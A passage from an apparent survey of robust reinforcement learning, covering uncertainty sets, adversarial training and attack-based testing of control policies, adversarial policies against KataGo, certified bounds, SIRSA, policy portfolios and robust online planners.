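A fixed radius of 1 did worse than training without robustness on Walker2d and Hopper. Its learning curve on Hopper was flat, a sign that the adversary was too strong. The self-paced radius did best on all four robots, but its leads over the next best method on Walker2d and Hopper were only 4% and 6%, well within the reported uncertainty. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the second-best method across all algorithms and perturbations. There were exceptions, such as DDPG on Hopper, where a randomly drawn radius did better than the self-paced one at every level of changed physics.

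It isn't clear that the larger set caused these gains. These simulators have no randomness for a KL adversary to reweight, so raising the radius adds no new environments unless the implementation introduces randomness. Satheesh and colleagues credit a side effect of the robust objective, which they say helps exploration and keeps the policy from overfitting to the deterministic dynamics. The tests also used random perturbations rather than searching for the worst ones, so they provide little evidence about worst-case value.

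The curriculum is a path to a radius that the designer chose in advance, and it may not get there. The update comes to rest where the two terms in the bracket cancel:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\frac{\gamma\,\bar\beta}{2k\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a price of 0.1 and $k=10$, training with a target radius of 1 settles at a radius of about 0.5. A designer who wants protection at the target radius has to check the final value of $\epsilon$ and increase $k$ if $\epsilon$ is below the target.

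### Attacks that leave part of the reward attainable

Schott and colleagues limit the damage instead of the perturbation. They call an attack $\alpha$-*reward-preserving* if, for every state and action, the best policy against it can still earn

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

$Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best attainable return without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best attainable return under the strongest attack in the set. If these are 10 and 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a return of at least 6.8 must remain attainable. Attacks can then be strong on open ground but must be weak on the bridge.

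The factory machine shows how this changes the target. With $p=0.05$ the best attainable return is 13.79. If the adversary can raise $p$ to 0.15, the best return falls to 10, which the machine earns by running slow. For $\alpha=0.6$ an attack must leave a return of at least $10+0.6\times3.79=12.28$ attainable, so it cannot raise $p$ above 0.07, and the best policy is to run fast. Because only a fast machine can earn more than 10, running fast is best for every $\alpha$ above 0, and the policy is no longer protected against $p=0.15$.

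Making the original uncertainty set larger doesn't restore the protagonist's incentive to choose a safer route. Schott and colleagues prove that if the strongest attacks destroy all reward everywhere, the worst reward-preserving attacks leave the actions ranked as they would be without an attack. The protagonist may still learn to recover from perturbations.

For neural policies, value networks estimate the returns, with a slowly updated copy of the protagonist standing in for the best policy. At each step, the program:

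1. predicts the return with no attack and with the maximum attack, and marks the level a share $\alpha$ of the way up from the second to the first;
2. tries 40 magnitudes and keeps the largest one, $\eta^*$, whose predicted return is still above that level;
3. draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution with 99% of its weight below $\eta^*$;
4. shifts the protagonist's observation by that amount, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of its action.

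The policy and value networks then learn from the resulting runs. Most attacks are much milder than you would expect from step 2, because the average draw is less than a quarter of $\eta^*$.

The experiments cover false observations on one robot, HalfCheetah, with three seeds. Schott and colleagues trained a policy normally for 20 million steps and then under attack for 30 million. The baselines used either a constant attack magnitude or one drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum. Policies trained at a constant magnitude did well when tested at that magnitude and worse at others. Training with uniformly drawn magnitudes gave broader protection. With $\alpha=0.6$, the new method earned more reward than both baselines without an attack and at every test magnitude from 0.01 to 0.2. Under two other kinds of attack, some baselines did slightly better at particular magnitudes.

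The designer still sets the maximum magnitude before training. A grid search on the same robot gave 0.3 for the maximum that defines $Q_{\text{worst}}$, 0.5 for the cap on the occasional stronger draws, and 0.6 for $\alpha$, so the method still requires the radius and adds two more settings.

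## Testing a policy inside and outside its set

Whichever training method the designer uses, the policy's worst-case value is still unknown after training, because the adversary may have missed the worst case. Measuring the policy's robustness requires separate tests, and their order affects what one can conclude from them.

### Four tests in order

1. Measure the return in the nominal environment. Comparing it with the return of an ordinarily trained policy shows what robustness costs when the model is right.
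2. Search for the worst case inside the training set. If the search finds a much lower return than the training adversary did, training has not solved the problem it was given.
3. Repeat the search with a larger radius, in several steps. This shows how quickly the policy deteriorates if the designer's set was too small.
4. Try kinds of perturbation that the set did not include, such as false readings for a policy trained against pushes.

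The factory machine shows why all four are needed. In the version used here, a fast day earns 2 and a slow day earns 1, the nominal $p$ is 0.05, and the training set extends to 0.10.

| Test | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, $p=0.05$ | 13.79 | 10 |
| Worst case for $p$ up to 0.10 | 10.53 | 10 |
| Worst case for $p$ up to 0.15 | 8.51 | 10 |
| $p=0.05$, and a slow day breaks the machine with probability 0.05 | 13.79 | 6.90 |

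The slow policy looks robust in the first three tests because no value of $p$ affects a machine that never runs fast. Only the fourth test reveals its weakness, and increasing the radius around $p$ would not have revealed it.

The second test has to come before the third because a policy that fails inside its set will probably fail outside it too. Someone who saw only the third result might enlarge the set when the fault was in the training.

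### What fifty samples can miss

A common way to do the second test is to sample environments from the set, run the policy in each, and report the lowest return. The lowest return in the sample can't be below the lowest in the whole set, so if the returns are measured accurately, this method can overstate the worst-case value but not understate it.

How often it does so is easy to calculate. Suppose the policy fails in a fraction $q$ of the set and the tester draws $K$ environments independently and uniformly. The probability that all of them miss the bad region is

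$$(1-q)^K.$$

A test with $K=50$ samples misses a bad region 7.7% of the time if the region covers 5% of the set, and 60.5% of the time if it covers 1%. If the policy earns 10 in most of the set and nothing in that last 1%, the measured worst case will be 10 in about 60% of tests. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 59 samples for the larger region and 299 for the smaller one.

Randomness in the runs causes an error in the other direction. Suppose 50 environments all have a true expected return of 100, but the tester estimates each from a few runs, with a standard error of 10. The lowest of the 50 estimates will average about 78. The tester can correct this by running the policy again in the environment with the lowest estimate and reporting only the new runs.

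A regular grid finds bad regions better than random sampling when there are few parameters. In a box with three parameters, a cube-shaped bad region that fills 1% of the volume spans about 22% of each range, so a grid with ten evenly spaced levels per parameter always has a point inside it. That grid requires 1,000 environments, and the same spacing with six parameters would require a million. Either grid could still miss a bad region shaped like a thin sheet, because the sheet could lie between two levels.

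### Training a fresh attacker

No grid can cover perturbations that change at every step, such as gusts or false readings, so testing against them requires a learned adversary. The adversary from training is a poor choice because the policy was trained to beat it. A better test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new attacker against it, as Reddi and colleagues did.

For false observations, current evaluations use three learned attacks:

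- Robust SARSA trains a network to predict the return that follows each of the policy's possible actions. It then looks for the false reading that steers the policy towards an action with a low prediction.
- SA-RL is the attack that SA-ATLA uses during training. Its policy learns which false readings lower the protagonist's return the most.
- PA-AD is the attack from PA-ATLA. Its policy has the same aim but learns which harmful actions to induce.

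All three attacks have settings, such as a learning rate, and a badly tuned attacker makes any policy look robust. The two September 2026 studies by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou therefore used 2,328 attackers for each method and robot: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA. Earlier work had typically used between 30 and about 200.

In the study that introduced Advis, Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of PA-AD against six defences and picked the most damaging 5% for each defence. These sets of settings overlapped very little. An attack tuned against one method and reused on another will therefore tend to make the second method look more robust than it is.

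The measured worst case also depends on the type of attack. Across the study's 18 combinations of method and robot, Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in 10, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in only 1, although more than half the attackers were PA-AD. On Walker2d, the policy trained with PA-ATLA had a return of 4,701 against the strongest SA-RL attacker, 3,736 against the strongest PA-AD attacker (the type used in its training) and 1,624 against Robust SARSA. Testing with SA-RL alone would have overestimated this policy's worst-case return by a factor of almost three.

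Averages over attackers can hide such failures. In one comparison of five policies, a policy whose score some attackers cut to almost nothing ranked above one that never collapsed, by both mean and median. Andam and colleagues therefore also report CVaR, here the average score against the worst fraction of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when that fraction is 2% or less, and SA-Reg does better at larger fractions.

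Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. In the other study, Andam and colleagues report that it took 1,382 CPU-hours per method and robot, while training a policy took about three hours or less of wall-clock time. Fewer attackers may be enough, since random searches over up to 56 settings of Robust SARSA came close to the strongest attacks from the full grid, though they never beat them. Both studies also used the attackers to choose which version of each method to report. The published worst-case results therefore come from policies that did well against these particular attackers, and new attackers might lower those results further.

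### Two benchmark suites

Results from different papers are hard to compare when each paper uses its own perturbations. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), offers six simulated tasks with ready-made uncertainty sets. Five tasks involve robots that run, hop, walk or stand up, and the sixth involves balancing a pole on a cart. Each task has boxes of physical parameters and a set of forces like those of Pinto and colleagues, with each force component between −3 and 3. To test a policy, the suite lays a grid over a box and runs the policy at every grid point.

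They compared five methods on the five robots, using the three-parameter boxes, ten seeds and five million training steps. The methods included RARL, the noisy action-robust method of Tessler and colleagues, and M2TD3, which trains an adversary to choose the worst parameters in the box. Scores in the table are scaled so that TD3 trained only in the nominal environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

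| Method | Worst case on the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy action-robust method | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst case and domain randomisation has the best average, as their objectives would suggest. Their worst-case ranking is uncertain, because the spread for each is about 1, which is larger than the gap between them. RARL has a better worst case than TD3, which has no protection, but a worse average. The action-robust method does worse than TD3 on both measures, but its adversary changed actions, so this was a test of the fourth kind for that method.

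Zouitine and colleagues also ran RARL and the action-robust method, each against the adversary it had trained with. The action-robust method got higher returns than RARL on four of the five robots, although its worst case on the grid was lower. The two adversaries had different powers, so these returns can't be compared, and they don't predict well how the policies would do on the grid.

Even a standard uncertainty set needs checking. The published range for the Hopper's torso mass is 0.1 to 3.0, but the nominal mass is 3.53. If that range is correct, TD3 trained on a robot outside the test set, while M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on robots from within it.

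*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes over 60 tasks, some with robot arms, robot hands or groups of agents. A user can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. These disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. The user can apply them during both training and testing, or only during testing.

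That last choice makes a large difference. When PPO controlled the HalfCheetah, its return fell quickly as noise in the readings or actions increased, especially if the noise appeared only in the test. A robust method called OMPO also did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's body changed shape, than in a fixed environment. In another test, a language model was given the task description, the current state and the reward, and generated false readings for PPO on the Ant. These hurt performance more than uniform noise from the same range.

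The experiments by Gu and colleagues provide little evidence about worst-case values, however, because most of the disturbances were random, and an attacker can easily outperform uniform noise. Researchers have so far used the suite mainly for tests of the fourth kind, where breadth matters more than a thorough search. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both suites as new and not yet widely adopted.

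### What a certificate proves

An attack can show an upper bound on a policy's worst-case value, while a certificate proves a lower bound that holds for every perturbation in a stated set, including those no attacker has tried.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a technique called smoothing. The policy adds random noise to each observation before it acts, so a small shift by an adversary is hard to distinguish from the noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each reading and $\delta_t$ the adversary's shift at step $t$. The set limits the total shift over the whole run:

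$$\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\le\epsilon.$$

The noisy readings with and without the adversary then differ by a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2$, and so do the resulting distributions over runs. From there, the certificate is another inner problem over a KL ball. Suppose a robot completes 95% of its runs with $\sigma=0.2$, and the adversary's total budget is 0.075. The radius is about 0.070, which in the machine example was enough to raise a failure probability from 5% to 15%. The robot will therefore complete at least about 85% of its runs, whatever the adversary does within that budget. (In practice the 95% is an estimate too, so the guarantee holds only with some stated confidence.)

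A certificate of this kind would guarantee nothing against the attacks in the Hopper tests by Andam and colleagues, because its budget is much tighter than it looks. In those tests, all 11 readings could be off by 0.075 at each of up to 1,000 steps, a total shift of about 7.9 in Euclidean norm. With the same noise, that gives a KL radius of about 770, while a radius of 3 is already enough to raise a 5% chance of failure to 100%.

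The proof also applies only to the policy with the noise added, as Chen and colleagues point out. An engineer who certifies the noisy version and then removes the noise to improve performance loses the guarantee. And a certificate for false readings doesn't cover a heavier torso or a slippery floor.

CARRL, an earlier method that Li and colleagues review, computes the lowest value a network could predict for each action if the reading is off by a limited amount, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. This guarantee covers only the network's predictions, which may be wrong. CROP can prove that a policy's action in a given state would stay the same for any error in the reading up to a certain size. It can also bound the return of a whole run.

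Li and colleagues trained policies to avoid variable returns as well as low ones. This generally raised the certified bound, especially for large budgets, but beyond a certain point, more caution lowered it.

### The Go experiments

The most detailed record of new attackers facing a defended policy comes from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that few people had expected a human win even with this handicap.

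The superhuman Go program KataGo loses to some very weak opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the surrounding ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although the adversary loses to human amateurs.

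In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The program gradually became immune to the original adversary. But after some further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* still raised the possibility that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

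In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that idea and two other defences. For each defended program, they trained new attackers that could query its network but not see its weights. The table shows how often the attackers won and how much computation was used to train them, including the training of any earlier adversary they started from.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions KataGo-style search examines | Attacker wins | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
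|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
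| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who by May 2024 had added to the program's training positions from several newer attacks, including two by Tseng and colleagues. Another cyclic adversary, with a larger ring, still won most of its games. It took 65% more compute in total than the original adversary, but KataGo had also trained for longer, so the ratio of the attacker's compute to KataGo's hardly changed. The "gift" attack was a new kind of attack. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, which is a good reason to start test attackers from several different points.

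The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo, examining 256 positions per move, soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. But the ninth attacker, which the final version had not trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. The defence did make some attacks harder, since a separately trained attacker did well when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but won only 4% of games at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the original won 66% of games against the defended version at 4,096 positions per move.

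The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The weakness remained, which suggests that the convolutional design had not caused it. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program without further training, and an attacker trained against it won 78%. The attack's relative compute in the last row is high because the transformer had received so little training. ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, resisted a collection of known cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network did, though not completely. Those positions were fixed attacks, and the other defences also passed tests of that kind.

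### A wrong set or an incomplete search?

In Go, the rules define the uncertainty set, which contains every opponent that plays legal moves. Even the gift attack uses only legal moves, so it is in the set. From this point of view, the set was right, but training failed to search it thoroughly.

KataGo's own defence fits that description less well, because it didn't include a search. The developer collected positions from known attacks and trained the program to handle them. In effect, its uncertainty set was a list of examples that didn't include the next attack. The nine-round defence did search, but each attacker began as a copy of the previous one and all of them used the cyclic attack, so they explored only a small part of the set. More variety would have taken a lot of computation, since the attackers already used 18 times as much as the defence.

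A third explanation is that the network generalised badly from the attacks the search found. The cyclic attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human who understands one can defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. As long as training on one attack protects against only a few others, even a much wider search may leave gaps. Tseng and colleagues see both too little variety in training and too little generalisation from it, and their experiments can't separate the two.

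Failures outside the set need a different fix from failures inside it. If a robot fails under a heavier torso because its adversary could only push its foot, training that adversary for longer may not help, and the designer has to change the set. In Go there are no more legal moves to add, so the designer has to improve the search or use a network that learns more from each attack. The designer can tell from the test results which case applies. KataGo failed in the second test, which used a fresh attacker and left the set unchanged.

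## What to do when the set is not known at training time

Designers can enlarge the uncertainty set and retrain when a policy fails because the set was too small, but this doesn't help if the conditions become known only after delivery or if every customer's robot faces different ones. Several methods postpone part of the choice of set until the policy is in use, though each still requires some decisions beforehand.

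### One policy for many sets

The most direct approach is to give the policy network the set as an input. On the factory machine, where a fast day earns 2 and a slow day earns 1, the network could take the upper limit on $p$ along with the state. It would learn to run the machine fast for limits below 0.111 and slow for limits above it. An engineer who learns that $p$ might be as high as 0.15 could then enter the new limit instead of retraining.

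Xie and colleagues call this *multi-set robustness*. Write $\Xi$ for a set of contexts and $\pi(a\mid s,\Xi)$ for a *set-conditioned policy*, which receives a description of the set as well as the state. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\Xi\sim p(\Xi)}\bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi,\Xi)\bigr].$$

The designer chooses $p(\Xi)$, a probability distribution over uncertainty sets. Within each set, the policy trains on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments, but across sets it maximises the average, so sets that are rare under $p(\Xi)$ have little influence on training. In the experiments, a centre and a width describe each set. The policy can handle new sets of this form, but it has no input for a set of another shape or for a parameter that never varied in training.

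### Parameters that the robot cannot identify in time

A set-conditioned policy alone must guard against the whole set throughout the episode. *System identification* narrows the set by estimating the context from the robot's experience so far. How well this works depends on the parameter being estimated.

In the peg task described earlier, two things are unknown. One is the step size of the arm's controller, which scales every movement by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The arm can estimate it by moving and measuring how far it went. The other is the size of the peg, which the arm can determine only by trying a box. An episode has time for only one box, so the arm gets this information too late to use it.

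Xie and colleagues call a context $c$ *non-identifiable* from a history $h$ if other contexts $c'$ would have produced the same history with the same probability:

$$P^{c,\pi}(h)=P^{c',\pi}(h).$$

The breakdown probability of a single factory machine is much like the peg size, since the operator learns little about it until the machine breaks.

When a parameter is non-identifiable, the best choice can depend on the objective. Suppose that success gives a reward of 10 in the nearer box and 6 in the farther one, and that 70% of the pegs consistent with the arm's experience are small enough for the nearer box. The nearer box gives 7 on average, so a policy that maximises the average chooses it and gets nothing with a large peg. With $\alpha=0.5$, only the worse half of the cases counts. The nearer box averages 4 over those cases, so the farther box is better, with a reward of 6.

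### How SIRSA works

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation), combines identification with caution about whatever remains unknown. At deployment it works as follows:

1. Start with a set, given as a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each parameter.
2. Pass the set and the recent history to four networks, each of which predicts the context.
3. Use the mean of the four predictions as the new centre and their standard deviation as the new width.
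4. Choose an action with the set-conditioned policy for this new set, and return to step 2.

The four networks learn to predict the true context of each environment, which is available during training. A value network is also trained, with the context as an input. The policy is updated to raise the CVaR, which is estimated from 50 contexts drawn from the current set. These cautious updates begin only after a long period of ordinary training, which takes up 2.5 million of the 3 million steps on the half-cheetah.

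The width in step 3 is not a confidence interval. The networks are trained to minimise squared error, so when the history contains no information about a parameter, the best prediction is the average of its possible values. Four well-trained networks would therefore all predict a medium-sized peg, and the set would shrink although the robot had learned nothing about the peg's size. In practice, imperfectly trained networks disagree, which keeps the set wider, but the set is still not guaranteed to contain the true context.

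### What the tests of SIRSA found

For the peg and half-cheetah tasks, training used 80 uncertainty sets with 10 contexts from each. Xie and colleagues then built 20 new sets around contexts that had not occurred in training. They ran each policy in 50 environments sampled from each set, took the lowest return as an estimate of the worst case, and repeated everything with 10 training seeds. (As the previous section showed, 50 samples can easily miss a small bad region.)

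EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of sampled environments, used the full range of contexts as its single set. Xie and colleagues also made a version of EPOpt that is conditioned on the set. "Identification only" estimates the context but maximises the average return. The policy in the last row receives the true context.

| Method | Peg, lowest return | Peg, mean return | Half-cheetah, lowest return | Half-cheetah, return on the full range |
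|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, single set | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2272 | 1516 |
| EPOpt, set-conditioned | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3806 | 3360 |
| Identification only | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3774 | 3608 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4146 | 4281 |
| True context given | 78.2 | 122.0 | 4246 | 4203 |

On the peg task, giving EPOpt the set raises the lowest return from 43.2 to 70.6, about two thirds of the way to SIRSA's. These results use the best of four values of $\alpha$, which was 0.5 for SIRSA on this task. Caution also helps, since SIRSA's lowest return drops to 73.5 at $\alpha=1$, where it maximises the plain average. This is almost the same as with identification only.

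The half-cheetah results don't support caution in the same way. SIRSA does best there at $\alpha=1$, and the lowest returns at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 3742, 4126 and 3583, with no clear trend. Identification and knowledge of the set may explain the whole advantage.

Single-set EPOpt was trained for exactly the range tested in the last column, so in principle a set-conditioned policy without identification should at best equal it. Single-set EPOpt's return was less than half as high, which suggests that its training went badly, not that its set was too large. With WCPG, another risk-sensitive method, the single-set version did better on the full range, at 3598 against 3055. A set-conditioned policy can therefore work well on the largest set, but the comparison doesn't show that it generally does better there than a single-set policy.

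Xie and colleagues also gave the half-cheetah policies wrong initial sets, with the true parameters 1.25 to 2 times the stated width from the centre. As this distance grew, the returns of SIRSA and the identification-only method fell more slowly than those of the set-conditioned versions of EPOpt and WCPG, because the first two could move the set towards the true context. That correction is possible only for parameters that affect what the robot observes. For example, if the stated set contains only small pegs and the peg is large, the arm will go to the nearer box and fail.

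In another test, the half-cheetah's parameters changed every 50 steps to new values from the initial set. SIRSA had a return of 4913, compared with 4336 for set-conditioned EPOpt.

SIRSA needs the true context of every training environment. This is easy to get in a simulator, where the program sets the parameters. With recordings from real robots, someone would have to measure each robot's mass, joint friction and other parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest learning a representation of the context from unlabelled data instead, but leave this to later work.

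### Several policies and a choice between them

A designer can also train a separate policy for each of several radii and choose among them at deployment. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does this with *meta-policies*, which are trained to learn a new task over a few episodes. For example, if a robot has to reach a goal in an unknown location, its meta-policy searches until it finds the goal and then returns there in later episodes.

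The uncertainty set here contains distributions over tasks. Training produces one meta-policy for each radius $0=\epsilon_1<\epsilon_2<\dots<\epsilon_M$, trained for the worst task distribution within that radius of the training distribution. A learned model of the tasks generates the shifted distributions. A larger radius makes the robot search more widely rather than move more cautiously.

Ajay and colleagues derive the cost of using the wrong radius in a simple version of the search problem. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible places for the goal, and that in training it is in one of 100 usual places 99% of the time. After a shift, it is somewhere else 20% of the time. The best way to search differs between the two cases. In their model, the average number of tries before the robot finds the goal is:

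| | Goal elsewhere 1% of the time | Goal elsewhere 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Search trained for 1% | 168 | 881 |
| Search trained for 20% | 263 | 500 |

With too small a radius, the robot needs 76% more tries after the shift, and with too large a radius, it needs 57% more when there is no shift. A robot that has both searches available can avoid these extra tries if it can find out which one to use.

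Ajay and colleagues use *Thompson sampling* to choose among the trained meta-policies. The program keeps a probability distribution for each meta-policy's average return. It draws one value from each distribution, runs the meta-policy with the highest draw, and updates that distribution with the result. Over time it settles on whichever meta-policy does best on the actual tasks. Each trial is a series of episodes, so the method suits robots that can repeat the task many times and survive the failures. It could work for a factory with hundreds of machines, but not for a single machine that breaks early in the trials.

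Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policies to complement one another instead of giving each a radius. They measure a portfolio by its *regret*. For each environment in the set, this is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the best policy in the portfolio, and the worst such gap is the portfolio's score:

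$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}R(\pi,P)\Bigr].$$

Their example is an actuator, such as a motor, with an unknown amount of slip $p$ between 0 and 1. The controller picks a calibration $c$ from nine evenly spaced values and succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single policy uses $c=1/2$ and has a worst-case regret of 1/4. With three policies, at 0, 1/2 and 1, the worst-case regret is 1/16, and with five it is 1/64.

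These figures assume that the controller always finds the best policy in the portfolio. If $p=0.2$, calibration 0 succeeds 96% of the time and calibration 1/2 succeeds 91% of the time. It takes about 190 trials of each before the difference is likely to stand out from chance (two standard errors). Adding policies reduces the regret in the formula but makes neighbouring policies harder to tell apart. To select a policy online, Engelen and colleagues use a standard rule that favours policies with a high average so far and gives a bonus to those with few trials.

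Finding a good portfolio is also hard. Just checking the regret of a given portfolio is as hard as deciding whether a formula made of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The paper's practical method divides the uncertainty set into cells, computes a policy for each cell, evaluates every policy in every cell, and keeps a few that cover the set well.

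A small portfolio may be enough. For the factory machine, "always fast" and "always slow" together have zero regret for every $p$. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study cases where the true model becomes known shortly before the policy has to act, so selecting a policy adds no regret. Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy consistently reduced regret the most.

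*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) postpones the choice of action, but its method still needs the uncertainty set to be fixed in advance. The method gives a menu of actions in each state, from which a person can choose freely, and certifies that no sequence of choices loses more than a fixed amount in any model in the set. In a study of blood pressure treatment, where the set was a range of forecasts, the limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. The method could offer a certified choice to 93.6% of the 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. Menus built without allowing for errors in the forecasts met the limit for only 0.2%.

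### Adding robustness to a finished policy

Herremans and colleagues leave training unchanged and use the radius only when the robot acts. Their planner predicts future states with the learned environment model and shifts each one, within the radius, towards a lower value. One to three small steps are enough to find each shift. The planner plans up to 40 steps ahead for the hopping robot and 5 for the reaching arm. It then adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the last state, and adjusts the planned actions over seven rounds to raise this total.

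The learned model is unreliable far from its training data, and the shifts push its predictions there. The planner therefore compares predictions from several copies of the model and ends a prediction early if they disagree too much. On the reaching arm, the planner without this check performed worse than no planner.

The planner's protection against changed physics came largely from the pessimistic shifts. Planning with the same model but without the shifts often gave no protection, though it helped considerably on the reaching arm. Herremans and colleagues compared the planner with the unmodified policy but not with a policy trained adversarially for the same changes, so it is unclear how much robustness a designer gives up by waiting until after training to address them.

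The radius still needs tuning. Herremans and colleagues raised it from 0.01 until performance in the nominal environment collapsed, tightened the limit on disagreement, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. On the hopper they chose 0.06, half the radius at which performance declined. Someone who cannot test under changed conditions would have to choose the radius without measuring robustness.

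The factory machine shows why the method has no guarantee. With a nominal $p$ of 0.05, the learned value of a working machine is 13.79. Suppose the planner allows $p$ up to 0.10 and looks one day ahead. A fast day is then worth $2+0.9\times0.90\times13.79=13.17$ and a slow day $1+0.9\times13.79=13.41$, so the planner runs the machine slow, although the robust policy for this set is to run it fast. The planner uses the worst-case $p$ for tonight but the nominal $p$ for every later day, so it overestimates the loss from a breakdown. It would have to look at least 13 days ahead to choose correctly. Longer predictions also helped on the hopper, but beyond about 70 steps the errors in the learned model outweighed the benefit.

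The planner is also slow. The simulated hopper takes a new action every 0.008 seconds, and planning 20 steps ahead took at least 0.09 seconds on fast graphics processors.

### Planners that solve the robust problem online

Other planners apply the robust Bellman equation, but only to states the system could soon reach. The designer supplies a nominal model, a distance and a radius, and can change the distance and radius before each decision.

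*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* introduces Robust Sparse Sampling. For each action in the current state, the planner draws $C$ next states from the nominal model. It repeats this from each sampled state to a depth of $H$, then works backwards. For each state and action, it solves the inner problem for a total-variation ball by moving probability from the best next states to a failure state worth 0.

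A theorem shows that the resulting policy comes within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the highest worst-case value if $C$ and $H$ are large enough, regardless of the number of states. But with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a radius of 0.1 and an error of 10% of the maximum possible return, the formulas give a depth of $H = 11$ and about $C = 62$ million samples per action, so the tree would have about $10^{89}$ nodes. The experiments used much smaller values: a depth of 3 with 50 samples, and a depth of 5 with 10 samples.

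One of these experiments used Frozen Lake, a grid on which a slipping agent must avoid holes. The planner's model overstated the agent's grip near the holes. When the error was 0.1, robust and ordinary planning had similar returns (0.177 and 0.172). When it was 0.6, robust planning returned 0.118 and ordinary planning 0.080, while ordinary planning with the true model returned 0.249. The robust planner was given the size of the error and was cautious only near the holes, where the model was wrong, but a designer would rarely know the size or location of the error.

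*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its samples on promising actions. The user can choose between several distances to define the uncertainty set. In the paper's version of Frozen Lake, the planner assumed a 30% chance of slipping, while the true chance was 10%. Without robustness, it succeeded 15% of the time. With an uncertainty set of radius 0.5, it succeeded 18% of the time using total variation and 58% using the Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport.

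Robustness alone probably does not explain these gains. When the assumed 30% was exactly right, the ordinary planner succeeded 10% of the time and the Wasserstein version 32%. With a correct model, a robust policy cannot beat the best ordinary one, so the ordinary search must have found a plan much worse than the best available. The robust version may have made the search easier.

In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, Massas and Indelman (2026) present CAR-MCTS, a planner that handles an unfinished search by tracking how much probability it has not yet explored and bounding what that part could contribute. Suppose 10 steps remain, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the search covers 92% of the probability at each step on average, even in the worst case. The unexplored part can then add at most 0.8 to the value of the explored part. The planner can discard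 an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and it can stop as soon as only one action is left.

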